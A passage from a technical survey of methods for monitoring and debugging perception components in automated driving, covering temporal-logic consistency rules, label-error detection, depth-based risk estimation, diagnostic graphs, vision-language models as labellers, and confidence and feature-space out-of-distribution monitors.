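P = ◇ [ τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≥ 1 ∧ □ ∃b. (b = a ∧ C(b) > 0) ]

Q = □ ∀b. [ (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ b = a) → C(b) = C(a) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
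|---|---|
| □ | in this frame and every later one |
| ◇ | in this frame or some later one |
| ∀a@x | for every object a in the frame, storing the present moment as x |
| ∃b | for at least one object b in the frame |
| C(a) | the class of a, with 0 for "no class yet" |
| τ − x, F − x | seconds and frames since the stored moment |
| ∧, → | and, implies |

The first line applies to every object in every frame. If the object has no class yet, P must hold, meaning that within the next second the object gets a class and has one in every frame from then on. If the object already has a class, Q must hold, and the object must have the same class in every later frame where its identifier appears.

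The formula is stricter than the sentence it translates. Because P contains "∃b" after "□", an object that starts without a class must be present in every frame until the recording ends. A pedestrian who receives her class after half a second and later walks out of view would violate the formula, even though she satisfies the requirement as stated in words. Writing the inner part as "∀b. (b = a → C(b) > 0)" removes the need for the object to stay present.

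Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the requirement on six frames from KITTI, recorded at 25 frames per second. They took the boxes, classes and scores from SqueezeDet and added the identifiers by hand. Every object has a class from the start, so only Q matters. The table shows the object with identifier 2.

| Frame | Time (s) | Class | Score | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) | First later frame with a different class |
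|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.04 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.08 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.12 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.16 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.20 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 | none |

Q fails from every starting frame except the last, which has no later frame that could make Q false. A single failure makes the whole formula false, so the sequence violates the requirement.

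The box edges help explain the violations. In frame 2 the box is about as wide as before and in nearly the same place, so the detector changed the class of the same object. In frame 4 the box is only half as wide. It matches a pedestrian box that has identifier 3 in frames 3 and 5, while the wide cyclist box is missing. That violation combines a lost box with a mix-up of identifiers. There is another mix-up when identifier 3 moves about 350 pixels to the right between frames 0 and 1, from one pedestrian box to another. The class rule does not detect this because both boxes have the class pedestrian, but a rule that an object's successive boxes must overlap would.

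If the requirement is too strict for a detector, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing it so that the class must be right in at least four out of five frames. Without ground truth, a program cannot tell which class is right, but it can require that one class dominates:

in every five consecutive frames of an object, the most frequent class occurs at least four times

STPL's grammar has no counting operator, so a formula would have to list the five possible exceptions one by one, whereas a program can do the check in a few lines. Frames 0 to 4 and frames 1 to 5 each contain three cyclists and two pedestrians, so the sequence fails the relaxed version too. It would still fail if an engineer corrected the identifier in frame 4, since only three of the five frames would then show a cyclist. It would pass if only one frame, such as frame 2, were wrong. This tolerance means a detector can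 give the wrong class in every fifth frame indefinitely without raising an alarm.

### What checking a recording costs

Some rules that STPL can express take a very long time to check. The problem is PSPACE-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore identify a restricted group of formulas, which they call "almost arbitrarily nested". In these formulas, once a new moment has been stored, the part that follows may not refer back to an object or time stored earlier. For a fixed formula of this kind, checking time is polynomial in the length of the recording, provided the regions are stored in a suitable way.

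The class requirement above belongs to this group because it stores only one moment, x. Another rule might require that an object leaving at the right edge of the image return only from the right. That rule is outside the group because it compares the object at two stored moments with its position at a third.

Checking a rule can be slow even though it takes polynomial time. The time grows with the square of the number of frames and with the number of objects raised to the number of object variables in the formula. On an ordinary laptop processor, a simple rule that all objects stay inside a given rectangle took 0.008 seconds for 200 frames. A rule comparing the region of each object across frames took 4 seconds for 50 frames, 16 for 100 and 64 for 200. In another test with three object variables and 25 frames, raising the number of objects from 20 to 40 increased the time from 2.4 to 20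 seconds.

At 25 frames per second, an hour of driving has 90,000 frames. If the quadratic growth continued, checking the region rule over the whole hour at once would take about five months. Splitting the hour into pieces of 200 frames would reduce this to about eight hours. The pieces must overlap by at least the time span of the rule, or a violation could be split between two of them and missed. Rules that compare objects over a whole recording can't be checked in pieces, so it helps to limit each rule to a second or two where the requirement allows.

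Similar rules that cover a short time span can also be run in operation. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) present a tool that receives frames one at a time and stores only as many as the formula needs. They connected it to the driving simulator CARLA and monitored YOLO together with a tracker, in scenes such as a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset. One rule requires that any object with a score above 0.8, away from the image margins, was also in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. Checking this rule took about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects in view. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only the computing time, not how many faults the rules found.

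Their second rule shows how easily a formula can go wrong. It is meant to require that each object's box overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 per cent. The printed formula requires only that the previous frame contain some object for which "if this is the same object, the boxes overlap enough" is true. That statement is true of any other object, because the "if" part is false. If the previous frame contains a different object, the rule therefore cannot fail, however far the box has jumped. Engineers should try each formula on a few invented sequences that break the intended rule before they treat an absence of alarms as evidence of correct behaviour.

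### Finding errors in the labels

A program that checks a list of objects works the same way whether a detector or a person produced the list. Engineers can therefore run the same rules on a dataset's labels, which matters because those labels later become the ground truth for training and testing.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a rule for objects that disappear. If an object has a high confidence score and is far from the image borders, but is missing from the next frame, another object must have been close enough to hide it. They used this rule to check the "largely occluded" labels in KITTI's tracking benchmark and found inconsistencies in 17 of its 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the program took less than two seconds to find three frames in which a car's label did not fit the others. In one case, annotators had marked a car as "partly occluded" in frame 10 and "largely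 occluded" in frame 11. The rule identifies labels to recheck, but a person still has to decide which of the two conflicting labels is wrong.

With hand-written rules, an engineer has to anticipate each kind of error. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) presents Fixy, a tool for which the engineer only has to name quantities worth comparing, such as a box's volume or an object's velocity. Fixy learns how these quantities are distributed in existing data, then ranks potential errors in new data for an expert to verify. In one example, annotators had left a truck unlabelled in lidar data, but a detector had reported it consistently over time. The engineer doesn't have to choose thresholds, but a rare object with correct labels, such as an unusually long trailer, may also rank high.

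### Faults that break no rule, and rules that break without a fault

Temporal rules cannot catch an object that the detector misses in every frame. If the detector misses a pedestrian for 100 frames because of her dark coat, its output contains nothing about her that could flicker, jump or change class. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume for most of their formulas that the detector always detects objects. Temporal rules also miss a class error that stays the same in every frame. The class changes before the Tempe crash would have violated a class rule several times, but the rule would have raised no alarm if the system had classified the woman as a vehicle throughout.

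Other kinds of rule cover part of this gap. The agreement rule raises an alarm if the lidar detector reports the pedestrian but the camera detector does not. Kang and colleagues also list rules based on changing the input. An engineer can insert an artificial car into an image and require the detector to find it. This works without labels because the engineer knows where the car is.

Correct outputs can also break a rule. In the parking scene with two pedestrians, the second comes into view from behind the first, in the middle of the image. If the detector finds her as soon as she appears, with a score of 0.85, it violates PerceMon's rule that she must have been present in the previous frame. An engineer can exempt objects that another object may have hidden a moment earlier, as the KITTI rule does, but the rule then no longer applies in places where people step into the car's path.

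Thresholds depend on the frame rate. Kang and colleagues did not use the flicker rule on nuScenes because its labelled frames come only twice a second. Half a second is long enough for a car to drive behind a lorry, so a gap of one frame no longer suggests an error. The overlap rule has the same problem. A pedestrian crossing the view at 1.4 m/s moves 0.7 metres between frames. If her box is 0.5 metres wide, the two boxes do not overlap at all, even if the detector is perfect. At ten frames per second she moves 0.14 metres, and the boxes share more than two-thirds of their width. A team that changes the camera's frame rate, or tests on a public dataset with a different one, has to set these thresholds again.

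High precision also does not show how many errors a rule misses. Kang and colleagues measured the share of errors that one rule caught, using human labels in place of model output. They bought labels for 1,000 random frames of the street video from the labelling company Scale AI and checked all 469 boxes by hand. The positions were right, but 32 boxes had the wrong class. A rule that the same vehicle must keep the same label caught four of them, or 12.5 per cent. One reason may be that the frames were random, so many vehicles probably appeared in only one labelled frame and had no other label to compare. The share might be higher on continuous video, but the rule would still miss a mistake that a labeller or detector repeats in every frame.

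A fall in the number of alarms is weak evidence that a detector has improved. Retraining it on the flagged frames may make it more consistent without making it more accurate. For instance, it may start to miss a faint pedestrian in every frame, when it used to find her in half of them. To check whether accuracy has improved, the team needs to count the remaining misses on some labelled recordings.

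### Systems that put out no object list

All these rules refer to boxes, classes or identifiers, which some newer systems do not produce. In these systems, an encoder network turns each camera image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that the planning software uses directly. Similar scenes should have similar embeddings. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to write rules with reference images.

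An engineer who wants to express "the gripper is not holding the object" collects images that show this situation and passes them through the encoder. For each new image with embedding z, the monitor calculates

δ(z) = the smallest distance between z and any reference embedding

The condition holds if δ(z) is at most a threshold ε. Operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" combine conditions over time. In one example, the rule is that the object is never grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last value exceeds the threshold, and the robot has grasped the object in that frame.

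Unlike a flicker rule, this approach needs labelled data to set the threshold ε. Kapoor and colleagues offer two methods, both using recorded runs with known ground truth. One chooses the threshold with the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall. The other aims for high recall. For each run, it takes the largest distance among the frames that really show the situation, then sorts these values and picks one near the top. With 99 runs and a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, it picks the 90th smallest. In at least 90 per cent of new runs, the monitor should then recognise every frame that shows the situation, provided the new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

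In a simulated navigation task, the second method raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. Whether that is the cautious choice depends on the rule, because a larger threshold produces more alarms if the reference images show a danger but fewer if they show a state that the robot must stay in.

Across three simulated tasks with robot arms, the approach averaged an F1 score of 0.817, against 0.790 for the better of two other monitors based on embeddings. It scored only 0.593 on one of the tasks, sorting blocks by colour. On five recorded episodes with real robots it averaged 0.813, while Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that received the images and a description of the desired behaviour, averaged 0.390. The Qwen2-VL model used was a small one from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current models could do.

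The approach was designed for use during operation, but developers can run it on recordings in the same way. They should interpret its alarms differently from a class rule's, because a class rule exposes a contradiction in the detector's output, whereas an embedding rule depends on the encoder representing the scene correctly. If the encoder for a car park gave nearly the same embedding to an empty lane and a lane with a distant pedestrian, no threshold could separate the two. Kapoor and colleagues encountered this problem in one of the five real episodes, where different phases of the task were close together in the embedding space and the monitor got their order wrong.

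## Comparing the component with a second estimate of the scene

Temporal rules cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame, but a second estimate of the same scene may include the pedestrian and so expose the error. The rule that camera and lidar detections must match makes this kind of comparison, but its alarms do not show how dangerous the disagreement is or which detector is wrong. Monitors built for the parking system estimate the danger, and a technique called diagnostic graphs helps locate the fault.

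### A depth map as the second estimate

FuzzOD compares the detector's list with depth and motion estimates from rigidmask, a network that works on camera images. Esen and Liao turn the agreement between the two into a risk level using fuzzy logic, which calculates with gradual terms such as "medium" and "high". They chose it because the estimates are not always precise. *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests a successor to FuzzOD that uses depth alone.

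FuzzRisk processes each camera image twice. The detector PGD produces its usual list of objects, and a network called ZoeDepth estimates the distance of every pixel. ZoeDepth does not recognise objects, so a program has to find them in the depth map:

1. It replaces each distance D with 1/D. The same step in depth then produces about sixteen times as much contrast at 5 metres as at 20, so nearby objects stand out.
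2. It subtracts the average of all such maps in the training data. This removes the road just ahead of the car, which looks much the same in every image.
3. It marks the sharp edges that remain, joins neighbouring ones into outlines and draws a box around each outline.
4. It gives each box the smallest distance that the original depth map contains inside it.

The program then pairs these boxes with the detector's boxes by the distance between their centres. For each pair it calculates IoU in the image and the relative depth discrepancy (RDD):

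RDD = min(1, (detector's distance − depth map's distance) / depth map's distance)

If the depth map puts a pedestrian at 10 metres and the detector puts her at 12, RDD is 0.2. A negative value means the detector places her nearer than the depth map does. Pairs that overlap too little or differ too much in depth do not count as matches. A depth-map box without a match gets the worst values, an IoU of 0 and an RDD of 1. FuzzRisk then averages both measures over all depth-map boxes in the frame.

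Averaging can hide a serious miss. If the depth map shows ten objects, and the detector matches nine perfectly but misses a pedestrian three metres ahead, the average IoU is 0.9 and the average RDD is 0.1, which look almost faultless. An engineer who runs the comparison on a recording can rank frames by their worst object instead. FuzzRisk also misses phantom objects, because the average leaves out any detection with no counterpart in the depth map.

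Liao and colleagues used nuScenes to test whether the depth map can substitute for ground truth. They calculated both measures for objects within 20 metres, once with the depth-map boxes and once with human labels. When a match required an IoU above 0.5 and an RDD within 0.1, the correlation between the two versions was 0.46 for IoU and 0.57 for RDD. With looser limits of 0.3 and 0.2, it rose to 0.65 and 0.72. The depth map is therefore a moderately good substitute, and is better at showing that an object exists than at locating it exactly.

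### From disagreement to a risk level

FuzzRisk is meant to predict the risk in a frame, defined as 1 − USC averaged over the frame's objects. It uses a simpler form of USC, which multiplies the covered share of the true box by the ratio of true to predicted distance, capped at 1. Labelled scenes provide the correct risk value, which the fuzzy system must predict from the two averages alone.

Each input can be low, medium or high, and a value can belong partly to two of these terms. For example, an RDD of 0.4 might count as 60 per cent medium and 40 per cent high. Handwritten rules assign a risk to each combination. A high RDD means high risk, because the detector has missed objects or placed them too far away. If RDD is medium or low, the risk is medium or low, depending on IoU. The system weights each rule by how well its conditions fit the inputs and combines the results into one number.

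Liao and colleagues built one version entirely by hand. For the second, they kept the rules and used a search algorithm to shift the boundaries between low, medium and high over 1,000 iterations. For the third, they kept the handwritten boundaries and chose the rules with particle swarm optimisation, which tries many candidates at once and moves them towards the best found so far. The version with learned rules predicted the risk with the smallest error on separate test scenes.

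Fuzzy rules are readable, so people can see what the optimisation changed. It lowered the risk for frames in which both RDD and IoU are high, where the detector gets the direction right but overestimates the distance. Liao and colleagues explain that the car would steer away from that direction anyway. This reasoning does not fit the parking system, where the detector's list controls only the emergency brake and an overestimated distance delays braking. The training target may have contributed to the change. If a prediction covers a pedestrian fully but puts her at 15 metres instead of 10, USC is 0.67 and the target risk is only 0.33.

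### Results on nuScenes and in the simulator

Liao and colleagues ran FuzzRisk on 110 nuScenes scenes with dense traffic, adding artificial noise, rain and snow to some of the images. They then counted how many labelled objects the depth map showed, separately for those the detector had found and those it had missed.

| Condition | Found by the detector and shown in the depth map | Missed by the detector but shown in the depth map |
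|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 881 of 1,180 (75%) | 382 of 1,279 (30%) |
| Rare objects | 650 of 958 (68%) | 521 of 1,253 (42%) |
| Artificial noise | 212 of 368 (58%) | 651 of 1,381 (47%) |
| Artificial rain | 402 of 614 (65%) | 376 of 922 (41%) |
| Artificial snow | 129 of 361 (36%) | 423 of 1,211 (35%) |
| Night | 148 of 795 (19%) | 149 of 495 (30%) |

The counts for rare objects add up to 82 more than the reported number of labelled objects in those scenes, which makes that row less reliable.

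In ordinary scenes, the comparison could have exposed 382 misses without any human labels. But the depth map showed nothing for the other 70 per cent of misses, so a frame without an alarm is weak evidence that the detector was right. Liao and colleagues do not report how many depth-map boxes matched no real object. In a car park, pillars and walls also produce edges in the depth map, and a detector usually has no class for them, so an engineer might have to dismiss many false alarms.

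In the simulated parking system, a safety controller slowed the car whenever the risk exceeded 0.5. In one scenario, the detector did not recognise a cow in the car's way. FuzzRisk raised the risk level and the car slowed in time. Without the monitor, it would have hit the cow. Liao and colleagues put the general rate of avoided collisions at over 80 per cent, but do not say how many runs this covers or how often the car slowed without cause.

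A developer would not need FuzzRisk to find the cow in a simulation, because the simulator's ground truth already shows that the detector missed it. The comparison is more useful on unlabelled road recordings, where the second estimate can come from a much larger network or from a lidar that the finished car will lack. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, suggest using a strong network's outputs as substitute labels. The developer would then check on a moderate number of labelled frames how closely the detector's disagreements with that network match its real errors.

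### Finding out which module is wrong

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish between fault detection, which is deciding whether anything in the perception system is wrong, and fault identification, which is working out which modules or outputs are wrong. Detection is enough for selecting frames to inspect, but engineers need identification to decide which module to repair.

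The diagnostic graph has a node for every possible fault and every test, and it links each test to the faults that could make it fail. One such test compares the number of obstacles the camera and lidar detectors find in the area both sensors cover. An algorithm then looks for the faults that best explain the pattern of passed and failed tests.

For example, a perception system might have a camera detector, a lidar detector and a radar detector, with a test for each pair. A pedestrian is standing in view of all three.

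| What is wrong | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | pass | pass | pass |
| camera detector misses her | fail | fail | pass |
| lidar detector misses her | fail | pass | fail |
| radar detector misses her | pass | fail | fail |
| camera and lidar detectors miss her | pass | fail | fail |
| all three miss her | pass | pass | pass |

If only one detector is wrong, the pattern identifies it, because both failed tests involve that detector. If the camera and lidar detectors both miss her, the pattern is the same as for a radar fault, so an algorithm that chooses the smallest set of faults would pick the radar, the only detector that was right. If all three miss her, every test passes and the system does not detect the error.

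There is a general limit on how many faults such tests can identify. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, take it from earlier work on computers with several processors. To identify any t faulty modules with certainty, a system of n modules must satisfy

n ≥ 2t + 1

Three modules allow one fault and five allow two, provided there are enough tests. For n modules to allow t faults, at least t other modules must test each module, and for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules must test more than p modules outside the group. If five modules form a ring in which each tests only the next, the limit is one fault, because each module has only one tester.

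The limit also depends on how reliable the tests are. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone examined obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which has camera, lidar and radar detectors and a fusion module that combines their results. They added 18 tests, which compare each pair of outputs for missing or phantom objects, position errors above 2.5 metres and wrong classes. If every test failed whenever one of its faults was present, the graph could identify up to five simultaneous faults. If a test could also pass when all its faults occurred together, the number would fall to three. Tests that can pass whenever any fault is present are the easiest to build, but they give no guarantee.

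Antonante and colleagues then measured how well the approach works without a guarantee, using ten scenarios in the LGSVL driving simulator. The scenarios included an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, at different times of day and in different weather. The most accurate method overall was a factor graph, a probabilistic model that learns from examples how reliable each test is. It correctly classified faults as present or absent in 96.7 per cent of cases for the modules' outputs and 83.0 per cent for the modules themselves, whose faults it had to infer from the outputs. Most possible faults are absent at any given moment, so these percentages make the method look better than it is. Its recall was 67.1 per cent, so it missed about a third of the faults. Its precision, the share of reported faults that were real, was 85.2 per cent.

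For detection alone, the much simpler method of raising an alarm whenever any test failed was correct in 89.1 per cent of cases, against 76.7 per cent for the factor graph, which can treat a failed test as a false alarm. Both figures come from only 165 test samples, drawn from the same ten scenarios as the training data. A development team could use the simple method to select frames and the factor graph to suggest which module to examine first.

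In another scenario, which was new to the factor graph, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera detector did not, so the test comparing them failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar detector missed it too. For a few metres, the camera and lidar detectors both indicated a clear road, so the alarm stopped. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

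### Whether both estimates fail together

The camera and lidar detectors missed the same deer although they use different sensors. How often such joint failures occur determines how much a second estimate is worth. Suppose two detectors each miss a share p of all objects, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. For small p, Gottschalk and colleagues show that the share of objects both miss is approximately

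ρp + p²

If each detector misses 1 per cent of objects and the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same object about once in 10,000 objects. With a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, both miss about 60 in 10,000. Comparing the detectors would then expose only about 40 per cent of either one's misses.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured this correlation for pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters or simple photographs. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while giving them different architectures made almost no difference. Training the networks to make different errors brought the correlation below 0.3 in one series, but average accuracy fell from over 91 to about 72 per cent. Networks given views of the same 3D digit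 from different angles had a correlation of only about 0.25. These are toy problems, and the correlation between real camera and lidar detectors may be quite different, but the results suggest that a different view reduces the correlation more than a different architecture does.

FuzzRisk's two estimates share one camera, so a dirty lens or glare can affect both. In ordinary nuScenes scenes, they tend to miss the same objects. The depth map showed 51 per cent of all labelled objects but only 30 per cent of those that the detector had missed. If the misses were independent, these shares would be equal. The correlation between the misses is about 0.45, perhaps because distant and half-hidden objects are difficult for both. It is close to zero in artificial snow and slightly negative at night, so a team needs to measure it separately for each condition in the ODD.

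Conditions such as dense smoke can also impair two different sensors at once, by blocking the camera's view and scattering the lidar's light. The same gap in both sets of training data may have a similar effect. If neither the camera recordings nor the lidar recordings contain deer, both detectors may miss a deer.

Proving that two detectors fail independently takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. Suppose a team wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that both miss the same object in at most one case out of 10,000. Testing the pair directly takes about 30,000 labelled cases without a joint miss. The team could instead show that each detector misses at most 1 per cent of objects, which is easy, and that the correlation between their misses is no higher than about 0.01. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing the limit on correlation alone takes about 27,000 cases,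 even if the true correlation is zero. This matters most for a safety argument that multiplies two miss rates. A team that only wants to find faults can use a correlated second estimate, as long as it does not treat agreement as proof that both are correct.

### Vision-language models as labellers and reviewers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *BetterCheck* (2025), which tested GPT-4o and the open model MiniCPM-V on traffic scenes, points out that such models can recognise far more kinds of object than detectors like YOLO, which could help detect cows and deer. But both models reported objects that were not there, MiniCPM-V more often than GPT-4o, and the paper concludes that any perception system using such models needs safeguards.

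*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and the open model LLaVA could replace human labellers. The models received 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes and were asked to list all road users and traffic lights, with the right number of each. Two people relabelled the images for comparison.

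| Model | Lists without any error | Objects invented | Objects overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 252 | 1,591 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 154 | 2,123 |
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 1,418 | 2,862 |

All three overlooked far more objects than they invented. A team that used such lists as ground truth would not notice many of its detector's misses and might count correct detections as false positives. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these results are more useful as a reason to test a model before using it than as a measure of what current models can do.

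Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tried a model as a judge. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o checked whether the other four answers supported the first. The judge accepted only 5 of 310 wrong answers, but it also rejected 633 of 690 correct ones, so it would save an engineer little work. Only 7.8 per cent of LLaVA's lists matched the labels exactly, so the researchers must have used a more lenient standard to count 690 answers as correct.

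A narrower question gives better results. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) run an ordinary detector over a labelled dataset and collect the places where its output and the labels disagree. They then cut out each of these parts of the image, draw the box on it and ask a vision-language model whether the box contains the stated object and fits it well. To test the method, they inserted errors into KITTI's labels. The table gives the share of these errors that each model recognised among the collected cases.

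| Inserted error | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Llama 3.2 Vision | Llama after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong class | 95% | 96% | 38% | 97% |
| misplaced box | 59% | 65% | 14% | 90% |
| missing label | 80% | 74% | 89% | 95% |
| box around nothing | 100% | 99% | 52% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini recognised almost every wrong class but missed more than a third of the misplaced boxes. This is a serious weakness for the parking system, whose detector has to locate pedestrians within a fixed tolerance. The further training closed most of the gap for Llama, but it used the same kinds of inserted error as the test, so real mistakes may be harder to recognise.

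On KITTI's original labels, the trained model flagged 71 cases, of which 39 were real errors. Someone still has to check each case, but 71 is a tiny part of the dataset. On the larger nuImages dataset, Vasa and colleagues deliberately used a detector trained on faulty labels. Only 19 per cent of the disagreements it produced were label errors, but the share rose to 78 per cent among those the trained Llama model confirmed. An engineer could review a detector's output in the same way, by collecting its disagreements with, for example, a depth map and then having a trained model check them.

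Vasa and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss an error that runs through the whole dataset. If labellers always marked cyclists as pedestrians, the detector would learn to do the same, leaving no disagreement for the vision-language model to examine. They also found that the trained model wrongly rejected some correct labels, often for rare or ambiguous objects. Deleting these labels automatically would remove difficult cases from the test set and make the detector look better than it is.

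Most of the 39 real errors were labels for objects completely hidden from the camera, which even a perfect camera detector would be scored as missing. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) deals with a related problem in building its test set. When it is unclear whether the images contain enough evidence for an answer, people decide using only the images the model receives, and the case is dropped if they cannot reach a defensible judgement. A development team can use the same check to separate visible pedestrians the detector missed from those nobody could have seen in the image. Hidden pedestrians are still a hazard, but retraining the detector will not help it detect them. The team would have to add a sensor or make the car slow down near places where people may be hidden.

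## Monitors built from training data and the network's internal signals

Comparing two estimates of a scene cannot expose an object that both miss. Engineers can also use the component's training data and the values that the network computes between its input and its output. If an image produces internal values unlike any from training, the output may be wrong even if it breaks no consistency rule and agrees with every other sensor.

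### Three checks on a runway image

Monitors of this kind can test three things, which researchers often confuse. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates them using the example of an aircraft whose camera must find the runway during landing.

| Check | Condition | Data the monitor reads | Example of an image that fails |
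|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | the aircraft is within the specified conditions | position and attitude from other sensors | a clear view from 3.5 nautical miles away, when the limit is 3 |
| OOD | the image resembles the training images | the image itself | a view from within the limits, but far brighter than the training images because of low sun |
| OMS | this particular model is reliable on the image | values inside the network, or its output | an ordinary view in which the detector draws its box around a taxiway |

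The ODD check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with six limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side. The OOD check measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges. For each property, Dario and colleagues fit a statistical distribution to the training images and raise an alarm if a new image's value is at the extremes, for example in the outermost 1 per cent. The OMS check runs after the detector and reads the values in the detector's last layer before the output. Each check caught some errors that the others missed.

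Many published "OOD detectors" read the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify them as OMS monitors, because an alarm could come either from an unusual image or from the network misinterpreting an ordinary one. Telling these causes apart is useful in development because the remedies differ. An image from outside the ODD does not require a better detector. An unusual image from inside the ODD suggests that training data is missing, while an ordinary image with unusual internal values suggests a weakness in the model or its labels.

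Engineers can also run the ODD check on the training set. Before training, Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic training images in LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches, and kept only the 7,868 (64 per cent) that were within the limits. The ODD also excludes fog and rain, but the dataset does not record the weather, so they could check only position and attitude.

### Confidence thresholds

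The simplest OMS monitor uses the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and usually converts the scores into values that add up to 1 with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is normally 1. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest p falls below a threshold. With raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, the largest p is 0.98, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 raises no alarm.

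Unfamiliar inputs can also score this high. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network named a digit with a confidence above 0.95. Raising T, called temperature scaling, spreads out scores that bunch near 1. In the example above, T = 3 lowers the largest p from 0.98 to 0.69. With T = 3 and a threshold of 0.6, the monitor filtered out much of the clothing and still accepted most digits.

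A network can have low confidence on a familiar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the confidence score reflects uncertainty about which known class is right, not whether the input resembles the training data. For example, a network may give bicycle and motorcycle similar scores when a two-wheeler is half hidden, even if the training data contain many such scenes.

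A confidence monitor on an object detector's output also cannot flag a missed pedestrian, because the detector has already discarded every candidate detection that scored below its threshold. During development, engineers can keep the discarded candidates and inspect those that scored just below the threshold.

### Distance in feature space

Other monitors use the network's features, the values of the neurons in one of its later layers. For a single neuron, an engineer can record the mean and standard deviation over the training data and flag any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the values follow a normal distribution, this flags about 0.3 per cent of familiar inputs. Cheng and colleagues warn in their tutorial against assuming this distribution without evidence. For an arbitrary distribution with a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the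 monitor flags at most one in nine familiar inputs.

Checking neurons one at a time also misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how neurons vary together. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures it to the nearest class:

M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of feature values for input x, μ_c is the average of these lists over training inputs of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how closely the neurons vary together. The monitor raises an alarm if the squared distance given by the formula exceeds a threshold.

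Suppose two neurons' activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. An input that produces activations of (2, 2) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4.2 from the mean. An input that produces (2, −2) has a squared distance of 80, although each activation is still only two standard deviations from its mean.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's features only works if those features differ from the features of familiar inputs, and nothing in training makes the network learn features that do not help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs using the Mahalanobis distance. The features of dogs and cats largely overlapped, and the AUROC was 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen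 unfamiliar input a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Even when the features do differ, only a few may be informative. Li and colleagues restricted the distance to the most informative directions, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average for four networks trained on ImageNet. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions chosen for one kind made the monitor worse at detecting others. A development team that tunes its monitor with pictures of deer might therefore make it less sensitive to something nobody has thought of.

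### A box around the neurons' values

Box abstraction makes no assumption about how values are distributed. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, run the trained network on its training data and record, for each class, the smallest and largest value of every neuron in a chosen layer. These ranges form a box. Their small worked example has two neurons, and four training inputs of one class give these values:

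| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Input 2 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Input 3 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Input 4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Box | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
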